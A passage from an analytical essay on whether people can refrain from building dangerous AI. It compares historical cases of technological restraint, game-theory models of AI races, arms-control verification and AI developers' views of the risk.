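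The Soviet Union's biological weapons and the United States' hydrogen bomb are exceptions to this pattern, because each country already had atomic bombs that could do much the same job. Officials in both countries suspected that their rival was building the same weapon or soon would be. Fear of a rival can apparently lead a government to build something that gives it little advantage.

Cost only partly explains whether a dangerous technology gets built. The Manhattan Project went ahead despite being enormously expensive, and almost nobody has edited embryos even though it is cheap. High cost mainly limits how many others can follow, so there are fewer builders to monitor. When the cost is low, one person can break a consensus, as He Jiankui did by editing embryos. The ability to detect cheating also matters mostly after the first builder has succeeded. It did not stop the Manhattan Project,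 but it later made a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons easier to enforce.

Clear warnings have not been enough to stop a dangerous technology either. President Truman's advisers told him what a hydrogen bomb could do before he ordered one. Mirror bacteria are the only past case in which the technology would clearly have endangered its builders too, and the biologists willingly gave up trying to make them. But the expected benefits were also small, so nobody can tell whether the danger alone would have stopped the biologists.

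Even if each of the seven conditions could take only two values, they could combine in 128 ways (2^7). The table has only five past cases, so many different rules would fit it.

### Grace's essay and the AI Impacts cases

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) challenged the assumption that trying to slow a technology is futile or extreme. She listed about ten kinds of technology that she guessed were valuable but that people pursue far more slowly than they could because of safety or ethical concerns. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food and new recreational drugs. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

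Progress can also be slow when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing. Nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they face are "feebler than commonly thought".

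AI Impacts, a research project that Grace has led, then looked for cases more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which somebody could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and reading, then study the promising ones. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated, eleven plausible ones they have not, and three others in which people passed up a large gain.

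Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from the three investigated cases:

- Geoengineering, here meaning the release of particles that reflect sunlight, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
- Nuclear power could save some countries tens of billions of dollars a year, but they have banned it or regulated it heavily. American safety oversight made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
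- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Ethics boards rarely allow them.

Korzekwa thinks social norms can hold back even valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support them. Regulators have reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something good. Scientists have the most influence early. For example, after one prominent researcher broke the taboo on studying geoengineering, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Limits on use can also slow development. Nuclear plants became cheaper as countries built more of them until about 1970, when opposition and regulation reversed the trend.

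His main doubt is about who would have profited. Society might have gained trillions of dollars from these technologies, but any one company or government may have gained closer to $10 billion. A company that develops AI can keep much more of the value, so it has a stronger incentive.

The project's definition also leaves out harm to the builder. If people sometimes give up profit to protect others, they should be even more willing to do so to protect themselves, provided they believe they are in danger.

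### Maas's survey of technologies left unbuilt

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected a broader set of cases. He counts technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, whatever the reason. He listed about 160 candidates, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well each case applies to AI, and cautioned that many needed much more study. Grace took some inspiration from his list, so the two collections are not independent evidence.

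*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes some odd examples of technologies that were banned or never built. For centuries, people in England did not build mechanised sawmills because many wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for about 250 years. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

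Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that most were abandoned. Only ten countries have built nuclear weapons, so roughly two thirds to three quarters of the programmes ended without one. Comparing countries' decisions about the same technology shows the effect of their circumstances more clearly than comparing bombs with embryos. But some of these countries only considered a programme, and most made their decision after nuclear weapons already existed.

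Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than rational self-interest would predict or people at the time expected. But he is not very optimistic about restraint in AI. Restraint was easier in some past cases because the technology needed long development with no profitable products along the way, a single institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were weak or absent for AI. Public opposition may have grown since 2022, but AI companies now earn billions of dollars from models that are steps towards more powerful ones.

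### Grace's argument that AI need not be an arms race

Grace compares three simple games, including an arms race and a "suicide race". In the arms race, building weapons uses up 1 unit, and a side with more weapons takes 10 units from the other, so each side does better by building whether or not the other does. In the suicide race, anyone who builds destroys everything, so a rival's willingness to build is no reason to build too.

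Her third game lies between these two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything, and otherwise they get the arms race payoffs. If the other side holds back, a side can expect to lose 1 unit by building and nothing by holding back. If the other side builds, it can expect to lose 6 units by building too and 10 by holding back. Each side therefore does best by copying the other.

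If the chance of destruction in Grace's game is below 45%, each side does better to build, regardless of what the other does. Between 45% and 90%, each does better to copy the other, and above 90%, each does better to hold back regardless. The lower threshold is ten times the 4.5% in the earlier game between two developers because Grace treats winning as almost as good as destruction is bad, while in the earlier game catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good.

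In a survey she cites, the median researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. At those odds, the situation is an arms race under her payoffs but a game of trust under the earlier ones. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to race, because they value winning differently.

Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The other side still does best to work only on safety, because half the benefit of its safety work goes to the rival, who will probably win. This result depends on the rival using the safety work, and Grace thinks her models are probably not very good.

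She adds that restraint doesn't always need a treaty. For example, hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to. If dangerous AI is bad for whoever builds it, accurate information might persuade most people not to build it, although some would remain irrational or want unusual things.

### Objections to slowing down

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, quoted in a reader's comment on Grace's essay, worries that slowing down could make a later takeover by AI easier. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a sudden leap when it ended. This is a good objection to stopping only the largest training runs. It is weaker against an agreement that also limits chips and research on algorithms, though such an agreement would be harder to enforce.

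Shah also expects restrictions to fall mainly on careful developers. A rule for companies that say they are building general AI might miss a company that sells equally powerful systems as "tools". A law that defined AI by its abilities or computing power would largely avoid this problem, but voluntary restraint would not. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their work, while Meta's chief executive opposed a coordinated slowdown.

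Another commenter doubted that people are as easy to convince as Grace suggests, because the commenter's own friends and family found the idea crazy. Grace had relied partly on conversations with drivers and a make-up artist. Later polls support her view that many people worry about AI, but people who worry about a technology may still be unwilling to give up its benefits.

### What the historical record leaves out

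Technologies that people built are easier to notice than those they refused to build, just as a new book on a shelf is easier to notice than the absence of one that nobody bought. One of the hosts makes a similar comparison in Hear This Idea's 2023 interview *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. Suppose people had a real chance to build 100 tempting technologies, built 80 and refused 20. If historians noticed 90% of those built and 10% of those refused, they would find 72 that people built and two that people refused. They would then conclude that people built 97% of the tempting technologies they could have built, when the true figure was 80%.

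A list of refusals has the opposite fault. It would contain the same 20 technologies whether people had built 80 others or 8,000. So neither Grace's list nor Maas's can show how often people resist a tempting technology. To estimate that, somebody would have to list technologies that looked feasible and valuable at a given date, and only then find out what happened to each.

Reasons for stopping are also hard to establish. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses an incident database and a survey of practitioners to examine why people abandoned or never developed ordinary AI systems, and finds that ethical concerns were one reason among many. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are at least as plausible a cause. He also warns against assuming that an abandoned technology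 could never have worked.

Many of the refusals were also temporary. Trials of strep A vaccines resumed, and Japan eventually adopted modern guns. Such delays can be valuable, but they don't show that people can refuse a technology forever.

Some of the technologies may never have been very dangerous. When the interviewers asked Grace whether people had ever slowed something truly risky, she described the pause in recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar meeting, but said she didn't know how dangerous those experiments were. Excessive caution about harmless things shows that people can resist a profit, but not that they can tell which technologies deserve caution.

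The biggest gap in the evidence is that very few of these technologies offered one builder as much wealth or power as AI companies and governments expect from AI. The atomic bomb did, and the United States built it. One case is too few to establish that such technologies always get built, but the fact that people have often refused to build less tempting ones is weak evidence that they would refuse to build AI.

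### Where AI stands

The strongest reason to expect somebody to build dangerous AI is the advantage it might give them. *On Inevitability* (2026) argues that people would not keep the benefits of superintelligence, because they would lose control of the economy it created. Even if this is true, a developer who expects to stay in control will still want those benefits. *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* recommends moving investment into "tool AI", which helps people without taking over all their work. This might reduce the temptation to build dangerous AI, but narrow tools would have to compete with systems that can do almost everything.

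Restraint is easier now because few companies are building frontier AI. *On Inevitability* counts only two, both in the same city and each spending hundreds of billions of dollars. It leaves out Google and the leading Chinese developers, but the total is small even with them included. The number will probably grow as the cost of reaching a given ability falls. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) warns that arms control is harder to sustain when more actors can get the technology, and when one country's cheating gives others a reason to cheat.

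People disagree about whether inspectors could detect cheating. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects military AI to be even harder to check than biological weapons, because software is intangible, changes quickly and has both civilian and military uses. Katzke and Futerman agree that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, because a country could train it in different data centres from those that run its military AI, so inspectors would learn few military secrets. Their argument applies better to chips than to algorithms. Governments must also want inspections enough to pay for them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority, but thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

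People agree even less about how clear the danger is. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models two ways of learning about a risky technology: developing it further and waiting. People learn more by developing it, but that may be irreversible, while waiting keeps open the option of stopping later. The paper judges the 2023 call for a pause premature in hindsight, because stronger AI models had caused no significant harm and researchers had learned a lot from them. That judgment is fair for those models, but experience with models that people can control may not reveal what happens with one they can't.

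A frightening demonstration could change what governments are willing to consider. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a short period after the Second World War when great powers seriously discussed avoiding a nuclear arms race. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it. Researchers have concluded from this that rivals won't consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. A comparable AI disaster might create another chance for such talks, if people survived with enough control to act.

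If restrictions on dangerous AI failed even once, the failure could be very hard to undo. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if somebody created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips able to run it. Korzekwa notes that past technologies have mostly become riskier as people built more of them, so a rule that stopped most projects prevented most of the harm. Stopping most AI projects would not prevent most of the harm if a single system could endanger everyone.

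### Whether builders think the danger includes them

The hardest condition to judge is whether the builder is in danger, because what matters is what the builder believes. The people able to make mirror bacteria came to fear the work themselves. Some AI developers share that kind of fear and continue anyway. Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* reports that the heads of the top AI laboratories consider extinction a real possibility. It adds that people inside the laboratories usually reason that somebody less responsible would otherwise build the technology.

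A developer who fears dangerous AI will hold back only if they also believe that doing so will make a difference. If a developer thinks that dangerous AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it, and nobody else would build it, holding back removes the whole risk. If others are 90% likely to build it anyway, holding back lowers the risk only from 10% to 9%, and the developer gives up the profits. The biologists who abandoned mirror bacteria were closer to the first case, because hardly anyone else was trying to make them.

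Other builders don't think they are in much danger. Scher and colleagues concede that the American and Chinese governments are not yet worried enough to agree to a halt. *On Inevitability* makes the more hopeful argument that if Americans can understand why superintelligence would be catastrophic, so can the Chinese. But people who share an interest in survival can still disagree about the danger. Trump and Amodei live in the same country and can read much of the same evidence, yet Trump says that whoever wins superintelligence wins, while Amodei wants the industry to slow down.
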